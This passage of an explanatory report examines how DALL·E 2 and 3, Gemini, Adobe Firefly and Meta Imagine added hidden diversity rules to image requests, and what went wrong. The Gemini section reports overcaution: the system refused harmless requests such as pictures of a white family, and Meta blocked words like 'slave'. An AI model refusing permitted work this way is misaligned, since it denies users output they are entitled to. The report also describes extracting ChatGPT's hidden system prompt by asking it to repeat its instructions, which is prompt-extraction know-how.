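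A rule about race and gender could not correct many stereotypes. Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL·E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting" and got a visibly disabled person listening to someone else. The problem disappeared when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde". Requests for "a happy couple" returned couples who appeared to be heterosexual, and an African man's house looked more worn than an American man's. Bianchi and colleagues present these as striking examples and didn't measure how often they occurred.

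### The case for and against hidden words

Like other post-hoc controls, the hidden words were quick and cheap to add because they needed no retraining, and OpenAI could remove them just as easily. Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Daily Beast that the measure was "better than nothing" and that one could argue the output is what matters, since people don't see the rest of the system. DALL-E 2 was about to gain a million new users, so a partial correction in July may well have done more good than a better one a year later.

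Fiesler also called the measure a "band-aid", because the model's own defaults stayed the same. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford similarly told New Scientist that a technical fix makes the system seem less biased but does nothing about the culture that produced the data. The old default returns when the rule fails to recognize a request as underspecified, or when another product uses the model without the rule.

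Secrecy was a separate and more avoidable problem. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that without transparency the public can't easily judge a model's quality or how much bias it has inherited. The conflicting audits of DALL·E 2 support her point. Participants in the forum thread objected that OpenAI was changing their requests without consent, and one pointed out that this would most affect people who choose their words carefully for a precise result.

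OpenAI could have addressed much of this objection by showing users the altered request, although that would not have changed the model's defaults. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI replaced the short added words with a full rewrite of the request by ChatGPT.

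## Letting a language model rewrite the request: DALL-E 3 from 2023

OpenAI had added a few words to DALL·E 2 requests. GPT-4 wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3, so OpenAI could give it instructions instead, and GPT-4 can distinguish a request for a pope from one for a firefighter.

In October 2023, the software developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT for an image of a posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco Grand Prix (*Now add a walrus*, 2023). ChatGPT wrote four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image, and added details such as yachts in the harbour. Willison could read each prompt by clicking on its picture, so the rewriting was less hidden than it had been with DALL·E 2.

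GPT-4 also rewrote every prompt that developers sent to DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*. In the forum thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, an OpenAI employee explained that the company had trained the model on very detailed descriptions, so it worked best with detailed prompts. Developers who wanted a short prompt left unchanged could only ask for that in the prompt itself. The employee suggested starting it with "I NEED to test how the tool works with extremely simple prompts" and telling the rewriter to add nothing.

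### Grounding a veterinarian

OpenAI used "grounding" to mean adding explicit attributes to a request that leaves them open, and wrote that it transformed a request only if it was "ungrounded". The image model follows specific words fairly closely, so naming a person's sex and ethnicity in the rewritten request largely overrides the model's defaults.

The system card's main example is the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian", which ChatGPT expanded into several different scenes. The card shows one row of pictures from before OpenAI tuned the instructions on bias and one from after. The first row illustrates the model's tendency to draw people who look white, young and female. After the tuning, ChatGPT gave more varied descriptions of the person as well as the scene.

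Describing only some of the people in a prompt may not be enough, because an ethnic term can also affect someone it doesn't describe, and the effect varies by term. In another example, OpenAI asked for a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar, and specified only the man's ethnicity. The violinist tended to look Asian too when the prompt called the man Asian, but her appearance didn't change in the same way when it called him African.

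### The leaked diversity clause

OpenAI did not publish the instructions behind the rewriting, but users extracted them by asking ChatGPT to repeat the text it had received. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* published a full copy and reported that different accounts produced the same text. Willison also extracted the instructions, and argued that models are very unlikely to invent such leaks because they are good at repeating text they have just been given.

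The text comes from a leak, and The Decoder noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), a study that reused a version of the text in a test interface, calls it "alleged".

In the October 2023 copies, the diversity clause covers "ALL images with people". ChatGPT had to add "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms", where descent means ethnic or regional origin. Both had to be stated briefly in the person's physical description. A request for a doctor might become a prompt for a South Asian woman who is a doctor.

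The October clause set no proportions for these attributes. ChatGPT's choices had to be "grounded in reality"; for example, people in one occupation should not all have the same gender or race. Where bias had traditionally been a problem, as with occupations, ChatGPT had to specify gender and race "in an unbiased way". These aims can conflict, and the clause left ChatGPT to decide between them. Most nurses are women, so a realistic set would be mostly female, while an unbiased set might be half male.

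ChatGPT could use "various" or "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. In smaller groups, it had to describe each person individually, presumably because a vague word would have left their demographics to the image model.

The clause exempted memes, the origins of fictional characters, and people who would not be visible in the picture. ChatGPT could adjust only descriptions of humans, and it had to keep the number of people the same and preserve the intent of the request.

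The clause had no explicit exception for historical settings or for attributes the user had already stated. ChatGPT could have inferred both exceptions from the instruction to preserve the user's intent, but that was one general phrase among several specific commands in capital letters. The clause took some account of context, but it relied on ChatGPT to recognize most of the cases where it shouldn't apply.

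A separate rule could make those cases harder to notice. When a request referred to a specific real person, ChatGPT had to substitute a generic description that revealed only the person's gender and physique. It also had to avoid revealing titles, so "Pope" became "religious figure". The substitution could turn a request for someone of a known ethnicity into one that left ethnicity open, and the diversity clause then required ChatGPT to choose an ethnicity. But the substitution didn't always remove ethnicity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became a request for "a well-respected elderly black politician".

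The leaked text mostly fits the system card. OpenAI wrote in the card that ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, added specific attributes to people and, after tuning, described people more diversely. The instructions to adjust only humans and to keep the number of people the same also address two failures that OpenAI reported there. The main discrepancy is that OpenAI described a step that applied only to ungrounded requests, while the clause begins by covering every person in every image.

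### Equal odds for every descent

The instructions had changed by 6 December 2023, the date in a copy that the GitHub user sinsunsan (2023) posted. ChatGPT now made one picture per request by default instead of four. The clause banned "various" and "diverse" altogether and no longer required ChatGPT to keep the number of people the same. It also had a new rule for ethnicity: "Use all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability."

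The clause listed Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White as examples of descents. "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing in American English, so an equal draw from this list would produce a white person one time in three and never an East Asian person. ChatGPT was free to add other groups, because the list gave only "some examples".

The change to one picture may explain the new rule. ChatGPT could vary the people within a set of four pictures, but with only one, the variety had to come from many separate conversations, and specifying a probability is a natural way to request that. The clause could not enforce the probability, though, because ChatGPT chose the words itself and the instructions gave it no random draw to follow.

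Equal probability also differs from the target for DALL·E 2, which OpenAI had based on the world's population. Conitzer and Leben, in an essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, use American doctors as an example. With the five racial groups of the US Census, equal probability would make 20% of the generated doctors Black, while Black people are about 14% of the US population and 6% of its doctors. A group that made up 1% of the population would also get 20%.

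### What OpenAI's scores show

OpenAI tested the rewriter on requests from its early trial and on others that GPT-4 had written. It checked whether ChatGPT added gender and race to the requests that needed them, and which genders and races it added. The company then compared two improvements, tuning the system prompt and having a second language model rewrite the prompt ChatGPT had written.

| Second rewriter | Untuned system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
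|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (launched version) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned for the task | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Each score combines accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's ideal behaviour. OpenAI warned that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 doesn't mean the system handled 64% of requests correctly.

Tuning the prompt alone added 3.2 points, while a second rewriter added another 11.3 or 13.1. Even the untuned prompt with a second rewriter did better than the version OpenAI launched. OpenAI had chosen that version partly to limit complexity and delay.

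OpenAI also did not report separate results for requests that needed added attributes and requests that ChatGPT should have left alone, which is the distinction that matters most here. The combined score could rise even if the rewriter improved on the first kind and got worse on the second. Even a correct prompt does not guarantee a correct picture. In 2025, OpenAI published measurements of the people in DALL·E 3's pictures.

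### Potato kings and other admitted failures

The system card describes problems with the rewriting, especially in early versions. OpenAI called the main problem "over-grounding", meaning that the rewriter changed details the user had provided or added attributes the request didn't need. It sometimes added extra people to a scene or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

One example is a scene of a palace built of golden potatoes and ruled by tiny potato kings. Among the potato citizens, the rewritten prompt included a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair next to a young white woman with freckles, although the scene gave no reason to specify human ethnicity.

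Adding one word about a person can also change the rest of the image. OpenAI compared two prompts for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. The word changed both the man's appearance and the blurred background. A rewriter that picks an ethnicity at random may therefore make the scene look as if it is set in another country.

The rewriting could also fail to diversify the people in an image. One request was for two employees of "The Bank of the People" holding signs that read "we the people". OpenAI reported that such a request could bypass the diversity step through the context of the chat, but didn't explain how.

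OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting could change a request's meaning, introduce its own biases and conflict with what the user wanted. It also said the resulting mix of people might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". It hoped to let users customize the behaviour later.

### A family with four ethnicities

Complaints from developers show that over-grounding continued after the launch. The API returned the rewritten prompt with the picture, so developers could see what had changed.

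One developer was building a journaling app that illustrated stories from the developer's own childhood. The request described a farm in the early 1990s, a boy of about ten, his parents and younger brother, and a man named Leroy Cook in a pickup truck. The developer posted the rewritten prompt in *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. It made the boy Hispanic, his mother South Asian, his father Black and his brother white, and it replaced Leroy Cook's name with "a Middle-Eastern man".

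The developer acknowledged that the request hadn't mentioned anyone's ethnicity, or even a country, and thought that the picture showed little of the added diversity. But the request did say that four of the people were a family. Families like the one in the rewritten prompt can exist, through adoption for example, but they are rare, and a reader of the original would not have pictured one. A rule that treats each person separately will miss that the family relationship limited the combination of ethnicities, even though any one person's ethnicity was open.

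In another thread, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a request for a girl called Kate making pizza with her friends became a prompt for five children: a Caucasian Kate, a Black boy, a Hispanic boy, a Middle Eastern girl and a South Asian girl.

Both rewritten prompts contain five people and use each of the clause's five distinct groups exactly once. If the rewriter had drawn each person's group independently and with equal probability, the chance of getting no repeats would have been

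5!/5⁵ = 120/3,125 ≈ 3.8%

for each prompt. People post striking examples and ignore ordinary ones, so two cases can't establish how often this happened. They do suggest that the rewriter sometimes went down the list within a single picture, which made small groups more mixed than chance would.

Participants in the pizza thread disagreed about whether this drawback was acceptable. One called the rewriting the least bad option until developers had better training data, while admitting that it produced oddities such as a South Asian dark elf. The developer who started the thread mainly wanted OpenAI to publish the rule so customers could decide whether to use a different model. Others pointed out that anyone could avoid the problem by stating the ethnicities they wanted.

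### "Ethnically ambiguous" in Bing's pictures

Microsoft also offered DALL·E 3 in Bing Image Creator, where a different phrase, "ethnically ambiguous", seems to have leaked into the pictures. The best available account is Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection*, which collects dated posts from X. On 2 October 2023, a user pointed out a garbled version of the phrase in a DALL·E 3 picture of a cross between a knight and an astronaut. Two days later, another user posted a cartoon of Charlie Brown meeting Barack Obama that contained a misspelled version along with "MALE" and "FEMALE". In November, a user who asked for Homer Simpson surrounded by swords got a picture with the words "Ethinically Ambigaus".

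As with the signs that exposed DALL·E 2's hidden words, the most likely explanation is that the phrase was in the prompt and the model drew it as lettering. The same unusual phrase is unlikely to appear by chance in unrelated pictures from several users. But the users inferred the cause themselves, and Know Your Meme cites no confirmation from Microsoft or OpenAI. We also can't tell from its collection how often the system added the phrase.

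The phrase also doesn't appear in ChatGPT's leaked clause, which required direct terms and exempted fictional characters. Bing therefore probably had its own instructions. If so, two products using the same image model corrected its default in different ways.

### When the clause disappeared

ChatGPT's diversity clause did not last long. Users who extracted the system prompt usually got the current date with it, so the change can be traced. Conitzer and Leben give the fullest account. Leben extracted a copy with the clause on 16 December 2023, and Conitzer found a month later that it was gone.

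Several other copies support them. Two are on pages that track the prompt over time, *System Prompt of ChatGPT* and *ChatGPT System Prompt*, the second of which comes from a business that sells prompts. Another is in a newsletter post, *Asking ChatGPT-4 about its 'system prompts', to prevent copyright infringement*.

The GitHub user gsans (2024), in *ChatGPT System Prompt*, gave the label "Feb.2024" to a copy that contains the clause. That date seems to contradict this account, but the copy is probably older, because its text gives 19 December 2023 as the start of the conversation.

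| Date in the copy or account | Source | Diversity clause |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2023 | sinsunsan | Present |
| 16 December 2023 | Conitzer and Leben | Present |
| 19 December 2023 | gsans | Present |
| January 2024 | Conitzer and Leben | Absent |
| 7 February 2024 | *ChatGPT System Prompt* | Absent |
| 9 February 2024 | *Asking ChatGPT-4 about its 'system prompts'* | Absent |
| 20 February 2024 | *System Prompt of ChatGPT* | Absent |
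| 3 October 2024 | *System Prompt of ChatGPT* | Absent |
| 6 December 2024 | *ChatGPT System Prompt* | Absent |

OpenAI therefore removed the clause from ChatGPT's system prompt between 19 December 2023 and the end of January 2024. No single extracted copy of the prompt is conclusive, but the February copies came from different people and contain nearly identical rules for DALL·E.

The reason is unknown. Conitzer and Leben note that the remaining rules mostly cover artists' styles, copyrighted characters and real people, and suggest that OpenAI had become more concerned with avoiding legal trouble. The public reaction to Google's Gemini can't have been the cause, because Gemini began making pictures of people only in February.

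The API seems to have kept the clause, or something like it, for longer. The developer with the farm story said they had already seen similar reports about Gemini, so the complaint dates from February 2024 or later. OpenAI had also written in the system card that the API and ChatGPT sometimes had different safeguards.

### DALL-E 3 after the change

Baum and Villasenor ran tests for the Brookings Institution in March and April 2024, when the clause was no longer in ChatGPT. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt described "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion. Slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some diversity, and people of Asian ancestry were notably scarce. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity, and the ten pictures they collected showed little of it. A few attempts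 returned scenery with no people.

Baum and Villasenor concluded that the words "a group of" activated a "diversity filter". The dated copies suggest a simpler possibility, that without the December clause GPT-4 was just inclined to write "diverse" before "group". The clause had banned the word "diverse" and required a descent for each person, but these prompts used the word and gave no descents. This explanation would also fit Baum and Villasenor's test of "a successful person", in which the rewritten prompts left sex and ethnicity open. However, nobody ran the same requests before and after the clause was removed, so its effect remains unmeasured.

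Other results for DALL·E went in the opposite direction. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) had predicted that DALL·E would favour men, but 73% of its pictures of "a pilot" showed women. That is well above an even split and even further above the share of women among real pilots. The rewriting may have contributed, but so may the image model, which already produced mostly women by default in OpenAI's early trial.

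The rewriter could also introduce stereotypes unrelated to a diversity rule. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined the prompts that DALL·E 3 received for people of various nationalities engaged in different activities. The word "traditional" appeared in 23.2% of the rewritten prompts behind pictures labelled "impractical", but in only 4.7% of the others. The word probably contributed to the impractical pictures, since the image model could only work from the rewritten text, but the difference doesn't prove that it caused them.

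By 25 March 2025, ChatGPT was labelling DALL·E its "legacy" image model, as Willison noted, and a replacement was coming. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 from its Azure service on 4 March 2026, so outside researchers can no longer repeat these tests there.

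## Gemini and its rivals in 2024: false diversity, refusals and a pause

By the end of January 2024, OpenAI had removed the diversity clause from ChatGPT. On 1 February, Google added image generation to its chatbot, Bard, as Android Authority reported in *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (2024). Google promised "custom, wide-ranging visuals" in *Bard’s latest updates*, free in most countries, with filters to avoid depicting named people. A week later it renamed the chatbot Gemini, and two weeks after that it stopped Gemini from drawing people at all.

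Google's Imagen 2 model generated the pictures, as the company said both at the launch and in its later explanation. Some research papers name Imagen 3 instead, but Google didn't add that model to Gemini until August 2024.

### From a Reddit post to a front page

On 9 February, a Reddit user asked Gemini for a photo of a "blonde-haired, blue-eyed, Scandinavian woman" and got a woman who wasn't white. DALL·E drew a white woman for the same request. Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* traces the complaints from there to a post on X ten days later, in which a user wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". The post showed images from requests for Australian, American, British and German women, and most of the women pictured had dark skin.

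The two posts show different errors. The Reddit request left little doubt about the woman's ethnicity, so changing it was over-diversification. "An Australian woman" leaves ethnicity open. Schoon reports in *Google admits Gemini is 'missing the mark' with image generation of historical people* that Jack Krawczyk, who managed the Gemini product, pointed out that a dark-skinned woman was not an incorrect answer. But if nearly all the women have dark skin, the default is too narrow, which is under-diversification, although the skew is the opposite of the one found in the early audits.

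The default also varied between users. When Adi Robertson, an editor at The Verge, asked Gemini for "an American woman", two of the women in the results looked white (*Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*).

Users soon moved on to historical requests. Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread the results, according to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator after it created a female pope and Black founding father* (2024). The table combines examples from one viral post with tests that journalists at The Verge ran on 21 February.

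| Request | People in the pictures | Who asked |
|---|---|---|
| "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" | A Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man who wasn't white | X user |
| "an image of a Viking" | A man who wasn't white and a Black woman | X user |
| "an image of a pope" | An Indian woman and a Black man | X user |
| "a German soldier from 1943" | A white man, a Black man and an Asian woman | Journalist |
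| "a US senator from the 1800s" | Three women of colour and an Asian American man | Journalist |
| "the Founding Fathers" | Almost entirely white men | Journalist |

Gemini's images of women of colour as US senators in the 1800s are the clearest example of misleading output. No woman served in the Senate until 1922, and Robertson objected that such images erase a real history of discrimination.

Some of the other examples are less clearly inaccurate. The Washington Post noted that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, and that several of the cardinals then considered likely to become pope were Black men from African countries. This makes a Black man, though not a woman, a defensible result for the prompt "a pope".

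On 21 February, Google acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised to improve them immediately, though it defended Gemini's wide range of people as "generally a good thing". By then Gemini was declining some historical requests. On a desktop computer, it would not draw Nazi-era German soldiers or a 19th-century American president for Robertson, but the phone app still drew the soldiers for a colleague. A request for Vikings failed for one journalist and worked for another. This inconsistency suggests that Google was blocking embarrassing requests piecemeal, although the company didn't say so.

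On Thursday 22 February, the New York Post printed one of the pictures on its front page, and Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people. A spokesman promised an improved version "soon", according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*.

### Google's two explanations

In his post the next day, Raghavan gave two causes. One was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". This explains the soldiers and the senators, because the tuning ignored their historical settings.

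The other cause, Raghavan wrote, was that the model had "over time" become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused to produce images for some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

Gemini's false diversity and its refusals were a bigger problem together than either would have been alone. People who disliked the ethnicities that DALL·E 3 added could state the ones they wanted, but Gemini users who tried this with the word "white" risked a refusal.

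Platformer attributed the refusals to the same prompt rewriting that produced the diverse soldiers. Raghavan's account, which gives the two problems separate causes, is more convincing, because a rewriter would probably change a request for a white family rather than decline it.

Both of Raghavan's explanations are vague about the mechanism. "Tuning" could mean further training of the image model, instructions to a language model that rewrites requests, or both. "Over time" is odd for a feature that was three weeks old. A trained model doesn't start refusing more requests by itself, so someone must have retrained it or changed the software around it, during development or after the launch.

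The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Gemini Incident Continues* that Google's explanation did not take responsibility for the refusals or say how the company could have failed to notice them. He thought Google had deliberately trained Gemini to treat a large group of requests as harmful, but conceded that outsiders might never learn how much of the result was intentional.

### Refusals to draw white people

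Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* contains the most detailed tests of the refusals. When its journalists asked Gemini to show a picture of a white person, it replied that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". Gemini also declined to show a Black person, but it offered pictures celebrating the achievements of Black people and then supplied pictures of Maya Angelou, Thurgood Marshall, Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey. It provided similar pictures for Native Americans and Asians but declined to do so for white people, saying the media had historically favoured them.

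Gemini probably retrieved these pictures rather than generating them, since they showed real, named people and Google's filters were supposed to keep such people out of generated images. The test is therefore better evidence about the chatbot than about the image generator.

Users' screenshots give more direct evidence of how the generator behaved. In one pair, Gemini refused to draw a white family, with the message that it was "unable to generate images that specify ethnicity or race", but drew a Black couple when asked for a Black family. Another user got a Black scientist and a Hispanic one but no white, "Caucasian" or "European" scientist. The Daily Dot reported a similar difference between requests for "happy white people" and "happy black people". In Mowshowitz's examples, Gemini refused to draw a white rapper in the drill style but drew a female drill rapper holding a Glock pistol.

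Gemini's explanation for refusing to generate an image of a white family can't have been the rule it followed, since it accepted the request for a Black family, which also specified race. A chatbot generates such explanations the same way as any other text, so they are poor evidence of Google's instructions. The difference in Gemini's responses to paired requests is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the chatbot's explanation.

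Nobody measured how often this happened. Mowshowitz observed that Gemini could refuse a request once and accept it the next time, so a single screenshot can't establish a fixed rule. Many of the screenshots also came from people looking for failures.

Gemini still drew white people in response to some requests. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter tried six requests that didn't mention race, including ones for an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and Gemini drew white people for all six. But there is good evidence that explicit requests for white people sometimes failed when matching requests for other groups succeeded.

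Platformer thought Google's first statement pointed to a bug rather than a policy, and hoped the company would confirm this. Raghavan did a day later, writing that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group". He didn't explain why the refusals had affected one group more than others. A model trained to avoid racist material might have learned to associate the phrase "white people" with such material, but this is a guess.

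### How Gemini probably rewrote requests

Raghavan did not mention prompt rewriting. The evidence about Gemini's rewriting is less direct than the evidence about ChatGPT's, because users had extracted ChatGPT's instructions in full but only fragments of Gemini's.

The best clues are in Gemini's own replies. It presented the nineteenth-century senators as "diverse", a word Robertson had not used. Know Your Meme reproduces a more revealing screenshot, in which a user on X asked for the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor. Gemini declined to draw specific people but offered a text description that included "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the user had not mentioned any.

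Those words had probably been added to the request before the language model answered it, and then appeared in the reply, much as DALL·E 2's hidden words had appeared on signs. One screenshot is not proof, since chatbots sometimes attribute words to users who never wrote them, but the phrase fits the pictures that other people were getting.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team and was then at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested two possible mechanisms to The Washington Post:

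- Google might have been adding ethnic terms to requests, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous".
- Google might have been generating more pictures than it displayed, for instance ten, and moving those with darker-skinned people into the four that the user saw.

The second mechanism fits the evidence less well. It can only choose among pictures the model has already drawn, so it would produce female popes only if the model often drew them unprompted. It also wouldn't explain the word "diverse" in Gemini's replies.

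The fullest account of the system comes from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, which relies on anonymous Google employees. According to them, Gemini worked in these steps:

1. The chatbot recognized that the user wanted a picture and passed the request to a smaller language model.
2. The smaller model rewrote the request as several descriptions of different people. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become an Asian mechanic laughing, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
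3. The image system checked these descriptions against rules on matters such as self-harm, children and real people.
4. It generated the pictures and checked them again before returning them.

Google had reportedly trained the smaller model on examples written by a third language model, which followed a several-page "preamble" on diversity. The training used LoRA, a method that needs little computation because it adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If that is right, Google had built the diversity rule into the rewriter's training and could not have removed it by deleting a sentence from a system prompt, as OpenAI could with its diversity clause.

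Solana's article is openly hostile to Google's diversity programmes, and nobody has independently confirmed its technical details. The basic design it describes is still plausible, because it resembles how DALL·E 3 worked and would produce both the pictures and the stray words in Gemini's replies. The claim that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity is much harder to assess, since it comes from one unnamed person.

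Users also cited Gemini's own replies as evidence. Valuetainment reported that, after some persuasion, the chatbot produced a reply stating that its code required it to add words like "diverse". This is the weakest evidence of all, because a chatbot's replies will often match what a persistent user suggests.

The programmer John Carmack argued that companies should publish such rules and "proudly stand behind their vision", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024). Publishing them would at least have shown whether Google's instructions made an exception for historical subjects.

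### Whether Google had tested it

Three Google leaders commented within about ten days of the pause. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told a conference in Barcelona on 26 February that Google had applied a "well-intended feature" too "bluntly", as Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024) reports. He expected images of people to return in the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon*.

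The next day, chief executive Sundar Pichai told employees in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) printed the memo in full. The memo covered text as well as pictures, because users had also found answers they considered politically slanted. Pichai promised structural changes, better launch procedures and stronger testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

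Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was more direct about the cause. *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a video in which he said Google had "definitely messed up on the image generation", mostly because it had not tested thoroughly. He also said that anyone who tried the system that week should find it "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered. Users could not check that figure for pictures of people because the pause was still in force. Brin may have been referring to Gemini's text answers, which he discussed in the same appearance.

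More thorough testing could have been simple. The statistician Nate Silver, quoted in Stratechery, argued that asking for Vikings or ice hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case". Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available.

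Solana's sources made the more serious allegation that people had warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. Brin's explanation doesn't rule this out, because a company can receive a warning and still fail to test for the problem. In a letter to Pichai on 3 June, Senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and J.D. Vance asked whether Google had known and which decisions had led to the "diverse" Founding Fathers (Office of Senator Lummis, 2024).

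Many critics blamed Google's culture. In *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees said that the company valued diversity over excellence. Their testimony describes the workplace but not how the image system worked. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, blamed a failed technical attempt to reduce bias and believed that nobody at Google had intended the system to draw female popes. If Google's culture were the main cause, companies with different cultures should have avoided the mistake.

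### Adobe Firefly's old white man

In March 2024, Albergotti gave Adobe's image generator, Firefly, requests like those that had embarrassed Google. Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the American constitutional convention of 1787 (Albergotti, 2024, *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*).

He describes Adobe as a more traditionally structured company with none of Google's history of employee activism. That weakens the argument that the errors came from Google's particular culture. Values may still have played a part, since both companies had chosen to make their pictures more diverse.

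Firefly also overrode an explicit description. Albergotti asked for a comic book character who was an old white man and got four pictures, showing a white man, a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Because each combination of the two races and two sexes appears once, the variation looks more like the result of a rule than an accident of the training data, although Adobe did not say how it arose.

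The problem predated Gemini's image feature. Albergotti found complaints from Adobe customers dating from May 2023. One customer was drawing a comic with an elderly white man in it, but Adobe's Firefly kept returning one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white character. The complaint drew little attention, perhaps because Adobe was a less prominent political target.

Firefly made the same errors even though Adobe trained it only on stock, openly licensed and public-domain images. This complicates Mitchell's argument to The Washington Post that developers should concentrate on choosing good training data instead of adding corrections afterwards. Platformer had cited Adobe as a company willing to pay for such data, because it had commissioned thousands of photographs for Firefly. Careful choice of data may improve a model's defaults, but it can't stop a rule that the provider applies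 later from making a historical picture inaccurate.

Adobe didn't withdraw the feature. It told Semafor that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events" and that these pictures were "inadvertently off base". It said it could correct such problems by retraining the model or adjusting filters. The defence is partly convincing for a design tool, but it doesn't apply to the old white man, who was fictional.

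### Meta's Imagine fails in both directions

Meta's image generator, Imagine, was available in Instagram and Facebook messages and on its own website. Meta had trained the underlying model, Emu, on public Facebook and Instagram pictures. On 1 March 2024, a week after Google's apology, Imagine was still making similar mistakes, according to Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024).

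A request for a group of people in American colonial times produced pictures of Asian women, and many pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group. A request for "professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms. The request didn't specify sex, and women do play the sport professionally, but a set of pictures with no men is even less realistic than one with no women.

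Meta's Imagine also blocked certain words. It did not respond to "pope", and the Instagram version refused requests containing "Nazi" or "slave". The block on "pope" was easy to avoid and did not correct the underlying fault, since a request for a group of popes produced Black popes.

Blocking the word "slave" may prevent degrading pictures, but it also removes enslaved people from what the tool can show, so a teacher can't use it to illustrate the history of slavery. Someone who asks for a historical scene and receives nothing can't tell whether the company objects to the subject or just couldn't depict it reliably.

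Meta did not immediately comment to Axios. PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) reported that a few days later the same requests returned a more accurate picture of the Founding Fathers and more typical football players. PetaPixel inferred that Meta might have fixed the problem over the weekend. Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford University, had described this approach months earlier, saying that companies were "playing whack-a-mole" and responding to whatever drew the most attention (quoted by Baum and Villasenor).

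A month later, journalists found that Imagine had trouble drawing people of different races together. Mia Sato of The Verge tried dozens of times to get an East Asian man with a white woman. VentureBeat's *Meta’s image generator has a problem with some mixed race couples* reported that Imagine repeatedly drew two Asian people, and that the one picture matching VentureBeat's request showed an Asian woman with a noticeably older white husband.

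CNN repeated the experiment with more combinations, which Thorbecke describes in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*:

| Request | People in the pictures |
|---|---|
| An Asian man with a white wife | Two East Asian people |
| An Asian woman with a white husband | Two East Asian people |
| A Black woman with a white husband | Black couples |
| An Asian woman and her Caucasian friend | Two Asian women |
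| A Black woman and her Asian friend | Two Black women |
| A Black Jewish man and his Asian wife | A Black man in a yarmulke and an Asian woman |
| "An interracial couple" | No picture |

After many attempts, CNN also got images of a white man with a Black woman and a white man with an Asian woman. But in all five failed pairs, both people were shown as the race of the person the request mentioned first.

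These requests stated both people's races, so a diversity rule had nothing to add. The likelier cause is the image model, which may have learned mostly from pictures of couples and friends of the same race. In DALL·E 3's pictures, too, an ethnic term for one person could affect how someone else looked. A hidden rule that adds ethnic terms can't fix this, because the request already includes them.

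VentureBeat called the failure the reverse of Gemini's. Imagine had shown racially diverse groups in historical scenes where they were inaccurate, yet it also failed to show mixed-race couples when users asked for them. Meta may have weakened a diversity rule in early March and exposed an older tendency to pair people of the same race. But no earlier tests of couples are known, so both problems may have existed at the same time.

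Meta's tool usually failed to depict interracial couples when users described each partner separately, and blocking the phrase "interracial couple" made this problem worse. According to the US Census figures that Thorbecke cites, about 19% of married opposite-sex couples and about 31% of married same-sex couples in the United States were interracial in 2022.

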